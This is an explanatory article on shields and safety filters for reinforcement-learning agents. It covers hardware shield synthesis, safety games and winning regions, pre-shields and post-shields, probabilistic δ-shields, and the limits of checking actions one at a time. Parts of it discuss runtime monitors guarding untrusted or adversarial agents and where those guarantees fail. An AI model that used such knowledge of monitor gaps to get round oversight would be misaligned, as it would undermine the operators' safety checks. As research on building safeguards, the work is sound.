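# Shields and Runtime Safety Layers in Reinforcement Learning, and the Limits of Correcting One Action at a Time

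## Agents, unsafe actions and trusted components

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. A shield or safety layer is a second component that sits between the agent and its environment. It checks each action before it takes effect and blocks, replaces or adjusts any that could lead to harm. The first work on shields for reinforcement learning appeared in 2018. According to the overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, researchers began with computer games and moved only recently to robots and autonomous driving. Shields and safety layers are attractive because nobody has to understand or trust the agent, provided that the component checking its actions is correct. But that component has to keep running, at every step in the simplest design, and approving one action does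 not approve the ones that follow.

### A car on a road that ends at a cliff

Suppose a car has to reach a car park near the end of a road that ends at a cliff. The *state* is what one needs to know about the situation at a given moment, here the distance to the edge (in car lengths) and the speed (in car lengths per time step). The *actions* are accelerate, coast and brake. Accelerating adds one to the speed, braking subtracts one, and coasting leaves it unchanged. The car then moves forward by its new speed. For example, a car that coasts at speed 4, starting 12 lengths from the edge, is 8 lengths from the edge one step later. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. Here it could be minus one for every step before the car reaches the car park, so that quicker journeys score higher. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for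 each action.

Together these parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a transition function P(s′|s,a), the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on the road already travelled. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

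$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

An untrained agent does not know which actions are dangerous. It has to try actions to find out where they lead, which is called exploration. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, point out that model-free algorithms, which learn without predicting how the environment will respond, typically have to commit safety violations before they learn to avoid them. Even a trained agent can act unsafely. The reward may favour risk, as with the self-driving car in Zhao and colleagues' survey that gets more reward for driving fast, and the agent still picks the action that looks best on estimates that may be wrong.

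### Penalties, constraints and runtime correction

Researchers have tried to keep agents from acting unsafely by penalising unsafe behaviour in the reward, limiting a separate expected cost, or correcting actions at runtime.

The simplest approach is a penalty, where the designer subtracts points when the agent enters a forbidden state. Thomas and colleagues worked out how large the penalty must be in deterministic environments. In their model, an agent that enters a forbidden state stays there and loses C points at every step from then on. They assume that once a crash has become unavoidable, it follows within H steps. If C is larger than (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max, where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, an optimal policy always prefers a safe action to an unsafe one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 1.73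 when H is 100, because discounting makes a distant crash count for less. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so a penalty doesn't guarantee safety during training, and how well it works afterwards depends on how close the agent's policy is to optimal. Thomas and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect predictions, which relies on the worst predicted outcome. Their practical algorithm uses the average prediction instead, because that worked better, and it reduced the number of violations on simulated robots.

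A constrained MDP keeps safety out of the reward by using a second function to assign a cost to each transition. The agent must maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d. The Lagrangian method, a common approach, turns this limit back into a penalty and adjusts its weight during learning. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) recommends whole-episode limits for quantities such as total energy consumption, and constraints at every step for avoiding accidents. A limit on expected cost is not enough to prevent accidents because a policy can meet it on average over its starting states while some states remain unsafe, a failure that motivates *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021). For example, the car could meet a limit of one fall per thousand trips and still always fall on one stretch of road.

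Averaging costs is useful when a known amount of harm is tolerable, because forbidding that harm outright can mean giving up reward. *ProSh* (2025) gives an example in which the best policy within the cost limit takes a risky action half the time, for a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.5. A classic shield would block the risky action, so the agent would never find that policy. However, constrained methods mostly lack guarantees about the training period. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) acknowledges that with deep neural networks, it is typically impossible to guarantee that the agent never runs a policy that breaks the constraint while it learns.

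Runtime correction can guarantee safety even when the agent's policy is bad, because it acts on the actions themselves. A shield with absolute guarantees prevents every violation from the first training step and continues to do so after deployment. However, *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that nobody can guarantee hard safety at every training step without prior knowledge of the dynamics. The designer needs to know only the dynamics that matter for safety, but that knowledge must be correct. The car's shield, for example, needs the brakes and the distance but not the location of the car park. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields built on single best estimates of learned transition probabilities can violate safety. Correcting actions at runtime is also not enough by itself to guarantee safety. Zhao and colleagues class several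 methods that do so as safe only after convergence, because the check is a learned estimate that starts out wrong.

### One step of the loop

The car is 12 lengths from the edge at speed 4, now with a shield in place. The agent observes the state and chooses to accelerate, which is its *proposed action*. The shield predicts where acceleration would lead and rejects the action, for a reason explained in the next few paragraphs. It substitutes another action, in this case coasting. The car executes this *applied action* and ends the step 8 lengths from the edge, still at speed 4. The agent then receives the new state and a reward, and the cycle repeats. A step at which the applied action differs from the proposed one is an *intervention*. If the agent had proposed coasting, the shield would have passed it unchanged.

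When the shield replaces acceleration with coasting, the reward for that step results from coasting. If the agent credits it to acceleration, it learns something false about acceleration, so *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield chose. In a variant of the loop, the shield first gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the agent chooses among them.

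Control engineers call such a mechanism a safety filter. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what to apply when the monitor rejects the action. The scheme may replace the action or, where actions are continuous quantities such as brake pressure, move it to a nearby acceptable value. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls these replacement and projection. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) instead distinguishes the two terms, using "shield" for mechanisms computed on a finite abstraction of the environment and "safety filter" for those defined on the original, often continuous, states.

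On real hardware, the loop can fail even when its logic is correct. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs fresh state estimates, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. For example, if the car's distance reading of 12 is one step old and the car has been moving at speed 4, the true distance is 8. The shield calculates that coasting will leave the car 8 lengths from the edge, so it approves the action. The car actually ends up 4 lengths away, too close to stop at that speed.

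### When braking comes too late

The shield blocked the car from accelerating because the car could not then have stopped before the edge. Accelerating would have brought it to speed 5 and left it 7 lengths from the edge, still on the road and with no rule broken. But a car braking as hard as it can from speed 5 travels 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 lengths before it stops, so it would have gone over after two steps. In general, a car at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 lengths to stop and is safe only if the edge is farther away than that. The stopping distance is 6 lengths at speed 4, 45 at speed 10 and 190 at speed 20. A fast car therefore has to start braking while the cliff is still far away and nothing about its position looks wrong.

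An action that causes no harm now can make later harm inevitable, which Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, regard as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. In their example, a car approaching a traffic jam can accelerate without colliding immediately, but doing so can make a collision inevitable whatever the car does later. A state from which harm is inevitable differs from a *bad state*, in which the harm has already happened. Thomas and colleagues call the first kind of state irrecoverable and count it as unsafe, whereas *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls it dangerous and uses "unsafe" only for bad states. That paper also calls a state dangerous if the environment could force the harm, so the possibility of ice on the road would add to the set of dangerous states even on days when the road is dry.

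The states left after removing both kinds form the *safe set*, the states from which some strategy can avoid violations forever. Computing this set for a whole environment is the task of shield construction. A check has to test whether the *next state* belongs to the safe set. Suppose a simpler check tests only whether the car will still be on the road after the next step. It allows acceleration at 12 lengths. At 7 lengths and speed 5 it allows braking, which leaves 3 lengths and speed 4. From there, braking, coasting and accelerating all take the car to the edge or beyond, so the check has no action left to allow.

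A designer can also add a margin so that the mechanism intervenes earlier than the safe set requires. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) gives the example of a car, which stops at least as far from an obstacle when the fallback brakes harder or the threshold is larger. Such a margin doesn't reduce safety, but it does reduce *permissiveness*, the amount of the agent's behaviour that the mechanism leaves unchanged.

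### Verifier, fallback controller and action prefix

A *verifier* is a trusted component that checks whether a proposed transition respects the constraints. A *fallback controller* is a trusted policy or solver that supplies a safe action when the verifier rejects the proposal. For the car, the fallback might be a braking routine. In a power system, it is more likely an optimisation program that computes a schedule from scratch, which takes far longer than a check. "Trusted" means that the safety argument depends on these components being correct, and it holds even if the agent is arbitrarily bad or hostile.

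In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove applied safety under two conditions. If the verifier checks every action before execution, and the fallback controller can supply an acceptable action in every state the system reaches, then no applied action violates the constraints, whatever the source of the proposals. The proof is short, but the second condition is the harder one to meet. The car whose check takes little compute fails it because, at 3 lengths and speed 4, its fallback controller has no acceptable action, even though its verifier works as designed.

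An agent may also propose several actions at once. The first k of them form an *action prefix*, and *committing* to a prefix means executing it without asking the agent or the fallback controller for a new decision. From 12 lengths and speed 4, the sequence coast, brake, brake takes the car to 8 lengths at speed 4, 5 lengths at speed 3, and 3 lengths at speed 2. The car can still stop at each point, so the whole sequence is safe to commit to. The sequence coast, coast, brake starts with the same approved action, but its second step leaves the car 4 lengths from the edge at speed 4, which is too close to stop, so only the prefix of length one is safe.

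### Violations, task cost and trusted invocations

Three measures describe how well such a system works. *Violations* occur when applied actions break the constraints. *Task cost* measures how poorly the system does its task, such as travel time for the car or the electricity bill for a battery. Zhou and colleagues express it as *regret relative to the fallback*, the extra task cost compared with letting the fallback controller act at every step, as a share of the fallback's own task cost. Low regret therefore means only that the system does about as well as its fallback, which may itself perform badly, as a car controller that always brakes would. *Trusted invocations* are calls to the trusted components. Calls to the verifier and the fallback controller are counted separately because they can require very different amounts of resources.

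A guarantee on one of these measures does not imply a guarantee on the others. Wang and colleagues tested filters on a simulated race car, running 100 trials per experiment and measuring progress by gates along the track. Seven of the filters completed every trial without a collision, and their averages ranged from about 94 gates to about 159. In a simpler simulation, a filter built on the numerically computed maximal safe set never crashed and averaged 80 gates. Another filter averaged 87 gates on its collision-free runs but crashed in 27 per cent of trials. Filters that each keep their own safety guarantee can also differ in how often they intervene. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs by the set of states in which they leave the proposed action unchanged.

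In their experiments on household batteries, Zhou and colleagues counted calls to the trusted fallback controller. When their system committed to every prefix that passed the verifier, with no check on cost, it produced no violations but had a mean regret of 0.445, meaning the job cost almost 50% more than under the fallback controller. When an adversary with full knowledge of the system wrote the proposals, the system again produced no violations, but it called the fallback controller at every step. A learned policy that replaced the fallback controller entirely made no trusted calls and had a mean regret of 0.503.

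## How the original shield is built and what it proves

### Shields for hardware designs

Shields come from hardware design. Engineers can sometimes prove that a circuit always meets its requirements, but a large circuit may be too complex for such a proof, and a component from another company may come without its source code. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit, the shield, that reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. A program builds the shield from those rules alone, so the work of building it does not grow with the size of the design.

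The main example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other. A table of forbidden outputs is enough to enforce the first two rules. The third depends on what the lights showed one step earlier, so the shield also needs a memory.

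A shield that always showed red to both roads would obey all three rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore require *minimum interference* as well as correctness. The shield may change an output only when the design would otherwise make a violation unavoidable, and it must then deviate as little as possible. They measure deviation in time steps. A *k-stabilizing* shield may deviate for at most k consecutive steps, counted from the design's mistake. If the design makes another mistake during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer limits its deviations. In one test, they planted a rare bug that made the controller skip the all-red step. The shield replaced a single output with red for both roads and passed the next output unchanged.

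For some rules, no value of k is large enough. Suppose a design must choose one of two behaviours at the start and keep to it forever. If its first output fits neither, the shield must pick one. If the design then follows the other, the shield must override it at every later step, so a single mistake leads to unlimited corrections. K-stabilizing shields also have trouble with bursts of mistakes. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) reports that Wu and colleagues criticised them for this and built a shield that minimises the deviation at each step. The 2019 paper extends the minimisation to a chosen number of steps.

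Building the traffic light shield took a fraction of a second. Shields were also built for nine sets of rules taken from a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. Six of these took between 0.1 seconds and about four minutes to build, and the other three were unfinished after an hour.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues), a 2017 preprint published at the AAAI conference in 2018, replaces the circuit with a learning agent. The traffic light rules concern only the lights and the emergency signal, so the hardware shield needs no model of the traffic. But an agent's actions change its environment, so its shield also needs a model of how that environment responds. Fulton and Platzer independently developed a related mechanism, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and used a theorem prover to check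 it.

### From safety rules to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction with a hot water tank. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand, so the agent has to learn when to open the inflow valve. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and nothing flows in when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second regardless of the valve setting. The tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

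The designer writes these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step", where one step is one second:

$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0) \land G(\text{level} < 100) \\
& \land\; G((\text{open} \land X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \land XXX\,\text{close}) \\
& \land\; G((\text{close} \land X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{open} \land XXX\,\text{open})
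\end{aligned}
$$

The last line requires the valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If the valve is closed now and open one step later, it must also be open two and three steps later.

The construction works for *safety properties*, which are rules whose violation can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The tank never overflows" is a safety property, but "the tank is full at some point" is not, because a tank that has stayed half empty for a year could still fill up tomorrow.

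A standard algorithm translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a finite diagram of states and transitions in which the current state records the parts of the past that the rules depend on. For the tank, these are the valve's setting and how much longer the valve has to keep it. Any sequence of events that breaks a rule leads to an error state.

A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the environment can respond to each action. The tank's abstraction contains the possible changes in water level and leaves out the heater, the energy use and all probabilities. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do and possibly more. Because it is coarse, it can have finitely many states even though the real tank, whose water level is continuous, has infinitely many.

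The algorithm then combines the two automata into a *product*, whose states pair a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction, and treats this product as a *safety game*. At each step, the environment picks an observation and the system picks an action. The system wins if the play never reaches an error state. Treating the water as an opponent prepares the shield for every flow that the abstraction allows, however unlikely.

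The real tank might also do something that the abstraction excludes, such as leaking five litres in one second. The game then moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, in which the system has won whatever happens next. The shield has to work only in environments that match the abstraction, so its guarantee ends at that point. With all error states merged into one and all paradise states into another, the tank's game has 602 states.

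### The winning region and the 93-litre limit

The safe set of such a game is its *winning region*, W. The algorithm finds it by elimination. It starts with all the states that break no rule. It then removes every state in which each available action could lead, for some response of the environment, to a state outside the set. Removing these states can leave others without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the step until nothing changes. In the notation of Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, T(s,a) is the set of states that can follow action a in state s, and each round computes

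$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

The procedure must end, because there are finitely many states to remove. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an equivalent version that works backwards from the bad states and takes time proportional to the size of the game.

A simplified version of the tank shows how the elimination works. The level is a whole number of litres from 1 to 99. The valve is either open or closed, and must keep its setting for zero, one or two more seconds. This gives 99 × 2 × 3 = 594 states. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed.

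The first round removes six states. If the valve has to stay open for one or two more seconds, a level of 98 or 99 could reach 100 or more within a second (four states). If it has to stay closed for one or two more seconds, a level of 1 could fall to 0 (two states). The next round removes three more. If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds, a level of 96 or 97 could rise to 98 or 99 with a second still to go, which the first round has just ruled out. If it has to stay closed for two more seconds, a level of 2 could fall to 1. Another round finds nothing to remove, so the remaining 585 states form W:

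| Valve | Seconds it must keep its setting | Levels in W (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| Open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| Closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| Closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| Closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |

The limits on switching follow from this table. One second after opening, the valve must stay open for two more seconds, so the level must be 95 litres or lower. The level can rise by 2 litres in that first second, so the valve may open only at 93 litres or below. Opening at 93 can bring the level to 99 after three seconds, which is within the limit, but opening at 94 can bring it to 100, and the tank overflows. Similarly, the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed, so the valve may close only at 4 litres or above. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same limits for the full game.

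Once the algorithm has found W, the shield's rule is short. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{\, a \in A : \delta(g,l,a) \in W \,\}$$

where A is the set of all actions and δ(g,l,a) is the next game state. All the planning ahead takes place once, before training. At runtime, the shield only has to look up whether the next state belongs to W.

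### Preemptive and post-posed shields

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A *preemptive shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. At 95 litres, with the valve closed, the list contains only "close". A *post-posed shield* lets the agent propose any action, accepts it if the next state is in W, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted action.

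In the basic construction, the shield can replace an unsafe action with any permitted one, as long as it always picks the same one in the same situation. The tank has only two actions, so if one is unsafe, the shield must use the other. With more actions, the choice matters. If a robot would hit a wall by moving north, it may be safe to move east, south or west, but only one of these directions may lead towards its goal. The agent can therefore submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield applies the first permitted one. The shield makes its own choice only if every action in the ranking is unsafe.

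A post-posed shield also works with an agent that has finished learning and was never designed for a shield. A preemptive shield needs an agent that can accept a changing list of actions, but it lets the agent choose among the safe ones.

### Rewarding an action that the shield replaced

Suppose the agent proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and a post-posed shield keeps it closed. The agent uses the resulting reward to update its estimate of how good "close" is in this state. The designer still has to decide what the agent should learn about "open", which it proposed but did not carry out, and Alshiekh and colleagues discuss two options.

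The agent can record a penalty for "open" and learn that opening the valve here is a bad idea, without the tank ever overflowing. However, nothing guarantees that it learns to avoid every unsafe action, so its final policy may still contain some.

Alternatively, the agent can record the same reward for "open" as for "close". The two actions then look equally good in this state, so the learned policy may choose "open". This is harmless while the shield is on, because the shield always replaces "open" with "close". If somebody removes the shield after training, the same policy can make the tank overflow.

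With either option, then, the shield must stay on after training. A preemptive shield must also stay on, because the agent never tried the blocked actions and has learned nothing about them. On the reward, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* both say the agent should learn from the applied action.

### What the proofs cover

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and interferes minimally. They give the details for the preemptive shield and say that the reasoning for the post-posed shield is similar.

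A shield is correct if the rules always hold and the shield always has an action to offer. Suppose the game is in a state in W. By the definition of W, for every observation that the abstraction allows, at least one action leads to a state in W. The list of permitted actions is therefore not empty, and every action on it keeps the game in W. A game that starts in W therefore stays there, and since W contains no error state, the rules always hold. This is true however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, provided that the game starts in W and the environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

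Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose the shield blocks action a. Then the environment in the game can force a violation after a, and it can do so in a finite number of steps because the rules are safety properties. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that chooses at random among all the responses that the abstraction allows, so the responses that force the violation have a probability above zero, whatever the agent does after a. This environment fits the abstraction and everything that has happened so far, so it could be the real one, and a shield that permitted a could fail.

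The shield is minimal only among shields that must be safe in every environment the abstraction describes. If the tank's inflow never actually exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres would bring the level to at most 97 after three seconds. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows an inflow of 2 litres per second. A designer who measured the inflow and tightened the abstraction would get a shield that blocks fewer actions.

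The result also does not limit how often the shield intervenes. If an agent proposes "open" at every step, the level rises until it reaches 98 or 99 litres, where the shield closes the valve because one more second could bring it to 100. The valve must then stay closed until the level is back at 93, which takes at least five seconds, and the shield overrides the agent in each of them. Then the valve opens and the cycle repeats. By the definition of Alshiekh and colleagues, this interference is still minimal, because each blocked action was unsafe under the abstraction. Bloem and colleagues used a different standard for hardware, where minimum interference limited the number of steps on which the shield deviated. Even a count of interventions can mislead. With a preemptive shield, the agent can propose only permitted actions, so the proposed and applied actions are always the same and the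 count is zero, although the shield blocks as much as a post-posed one.

The proof also doesn't cover task performance. The replacement action only has to be safe, so a shield that always picks the safe action that is worst for the task still satisfies both results. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises post-posed shields because they can force safe but suboptimal behaviour. It adds that intervening only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action may cause oscillations at the edge of the safe set, much like those in the tank.

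### Learning behind a shield

A learning algorithm *converges* if its policy approaches an optimal one as it gathers more experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield preserves convergence, even though the agent's actions no longer always have their usual effects. The shield and the environment together form a new MDP, in which a preemptive shield removes some actions and a post-posed shield gives each blocked action the effects of its replacement. An algorithm that converges on every ordinary MDP therefore converges on this one too.

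The argument requires the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For example, if the agent proposes opening the valve at 50 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed when it has been closed for one second but lets it open after three. An agent that observes only the water level would see the same action at the same level lead to different results, with no visible reason. Alshiekh and colleagues drop this requirement for rules about single moments, such as "the level is never above 99", as long as the current observation also determines the state of the abstraction.

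The shield must also use the same rule for correcting actions throughout training. If none of the actions the agent ranks is safe, the shield may choose a replacement at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. A shield that becomes stricter or more lenient as it learns about the environment does not meet this condition.

The agent converges to the best policy the shield allows, which may be worse than the best safe policy in the real environment. For example, if the tank used the least energy at 98 litres and its real inflow were low, the shield would still prevent the agent from opening the valve at 94 litres to get there quickly. The result also does not establish how fast the agent learns. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that shields often speed up learning, especially when rewards are rare, because the agent spends its time on safe states. It also warns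 that they can slow learning, since experience of unsafe states can help an agent generalise.

### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments. Two were grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. On the 9 by 9 grid, the robot could not hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On the 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and a moving opponent. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to build, respectively, using an exact model of each grid as the abstraction. The agents used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state.

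In both grids, only the unshielded agents ever received negative rewards. On the larger grid, the only version to find the optimal path was one in which the agent ranked three actions and received no penalty for proposals that the shield replaced. Agents that proposed one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse paths. But penalties did not always do harm. On the smaller grid, a shielded agent that ranked three actions and received penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions did not.

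The second environment was a car that had to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area. It moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took 2 seconds to build. The agent was a deep Q-network, in which a neural network replaces the table of values. Without a shield, the car still crashed at the end of training. With a shield and no penalties, it learned faster and never crashed.

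The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine picks up divers. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing when it had plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the simulator, which is easier than measuring them on a real machine. The shielded agent broke neither rule and performed about as well as the unshielded one.

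The shield for the water tank took less than a second to build. Agents using Q-learning or SARSA, which also learns a table of values, found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but the shielded agents found it much sooner.

These results agree with the proofs on safety and suggest that shields need not harm learning. But the environments were small, and someone had to supply each abstraction. The paper reports rewards and the time needed to build the shields, but not how often they intervened.

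More recent experiments also found that shielded agents learn faster, but differ on whether an unshielded agent eventually catches up. In a demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers packages while avoiding buildings and a second drone, which the shield's model treats as trying to collide with it. Over five runs, the unshielded agent eventually reached a similar reward, but the shielded agent reached it much sooner and never broke the safety rule. In a similar test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), an agent had to reach a goal without an opponent catching it. The unshielded agent did not learn to avoid the opponent, and its reward stayed low throughout training.

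### Pre-shields and post-shields in current work

Recent papers usually call the two types *pre-shields* and *post-shields*. Pranger and Könighofer define a pre-shield as a function from a state to a set of admissible actions, and a post-shield as a function from a state and a proposed action to an applied action. Both limit the risk of a later violation, and a limit of zero gives the original rule. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits the least risky ones. This never happens in the original construction, because every state in W has a safe action.

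The new definition of a post-shield also requires the user to choose the replacement explicitly, by supplying a fallback function. This function might return a fixed action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the agent rates highest. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the choice to the implementation and, in its experiments, uses the best permitted action according to the agent's table of values. Using the best permitted action has much the same effect as using a complete ranking of every action by the agent.

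Which type to use depends partly on the learning algorithm. According to Pranger and Könighofer, a pre-shield needs an algorithm that accepts a mask, a list marking each action as permitted or forbidden. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but its corrections can bias what the agent learns. Their software library, TempestPy, provides both types for standard reinforcement learning programs. The user must supply a model of the environment, except for a set of grid worlds whose models the library generates. The library also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small models.

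Cano and colleagues derive both types from a *maximally permissive winning strategy*, which permits every action that some winning strategy could take. These are the permitted actions that W yields in the original construction. They extend it to limits on speed, acceleration and higher derivatives of position. A limit on acceleration involves three successive positions, so the shield must remember the previous position as well as the present one. In general, a limit on the kth derivative requires a memory of k positions, and they prove that for some such limits no smaller memory is enough.

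This memory makes the game much larger. On a grid of about 540 by 120 positions with several of these limits, the standard construction did not finish within 60 seconds. Cano and colleagues also developed a method that deals with the limits one at a time, starting with position and speed, and discards losing states before adding the next limit. This method took 24 seconds on the same problem. On another problem of the same size with looser limits, it discarded nothing in the early rounds and also ran out of time.

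## Shields that allow a limited risk

### Why a classical shield keeps the car parked

A classical shield guards against every outcome its model allows. In a random environment, this can leave the agent with almost no allowed actions. Suppose the brakes of the car on the cliff road fail once in every thousand attempts, leaving its speed unchanged. In the safety game, the brakes may fail every time, so no moving car is certain to stop before the edge, and the safe set contains only states in which the car stands still. The shield therefore never lets a stationary car set off, and it can guarantee nothing if the car starts out moving.

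The alternative is to accept a violation with some small probability. The designer then has to know how likely each transition is, as well as which transitions are possible. Let V_min(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from state s. If the agent takes action a in s and then behaves as safely as possible, its risk is

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_{\min}(s')$$

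The *δ-shield*, which Jansen and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares these two numbers. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give a rule under which the shield allows action a in state s if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only actions with the lowest achievable risk pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 every action passes. The shield replaces a blocked action with one that has the lowest risk.

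The δ-shield limits an action's risk to a multiple of the lowest available risk, so when the lowest risk is zero, it allows only actions with zero risk. A parked car is perfectly safe, for example, so the shield keeps it parked for any δ above zero. An additive version instead tolerates a fixed amount of risk above the minimum. Pranger and Könighofer use a third rule, which allows an action if Q_min(s,a) is below a fixed limit, regardless of the risk of other actions.

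### How small risks add up

All three rules judge one action at a time, but small risks add up over many steps. If each of 1,000 steps has an independent 0.1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. To keep the overall chance below 1%, the risk at each step would have to be no more than about 0.001%.

Q_min covers the whole future, but it doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. At the next step, the shield uses a value calculated the same way, even though the agent has just taken a risk.

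In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three stages, the last of which carries an unavoidable 10% risk of an accident. In each of the first two, the agent can take a careful action, which is harmless, or a risky one, which causes an accident 10% of the time. The total risk is 10% if the agent is careful twice, 19% if it takes one risky action and 27.1% if it takes two. Suppose the limit on total risk is 20%. In the first stage, the risky action has Q_min = 0.19 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.1. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action because 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095, which is less than 0.1. The numbers are the same in the second stage, so the shield allows the risky action again, and an agent that takes it both times exceeds the limit. The right decision in the second stage depends on what the agent did in the first, which a δ-shield doesn't record.

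Limits on single actions can still be useful. Pranger and Könighofer tested two of them in MiniGridSafe, their collection of grid worlds for safety experiments. The agent had to reach a goal by crossing slippery tiles next to lava, where it slipped with probability 0.1, either north or south depending on the tile's slope. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into the lava. They trained agents with a limit of 0.01, with a limit of 0.001 and without a shield, averaging over five runs each. The shield kept the agent at a minimum distance from the lava that depended on the limit. With either limit, the agent earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

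Some accidents happened despite the shield, which is unsurprising because the limit of 0.01 applied to each action, and risk can accumulate over a journey and even more over a training run. Pranger and Könighofer set the limit to zero for their test with an opponent.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues looked for a shield that limits the total risk. They define a shield as a function of the history, which contains the states so far, the actions taken and the probabilities with which the agent chose them. The probabilities matter because an agent that takes a risky action one time in ten creates less risk than one that always takes it, even if both took it this time. Given the history and the agent's proposed probabilities for the next action, the shield either leaves the proposal unchanged or restricts it to the actions with the lowest risk.

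Let ν be the highest acceptable probability of ever reaching a bad state, measured from the start. Heck and colleagues would like a shield to have two properties:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy reaches a bad state with probability at most ν.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if a policy already meets this limit without a shield, the shield never changes it.

The classical shield has both when ν is zero. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield has both. The environment needs only five states and no loops.

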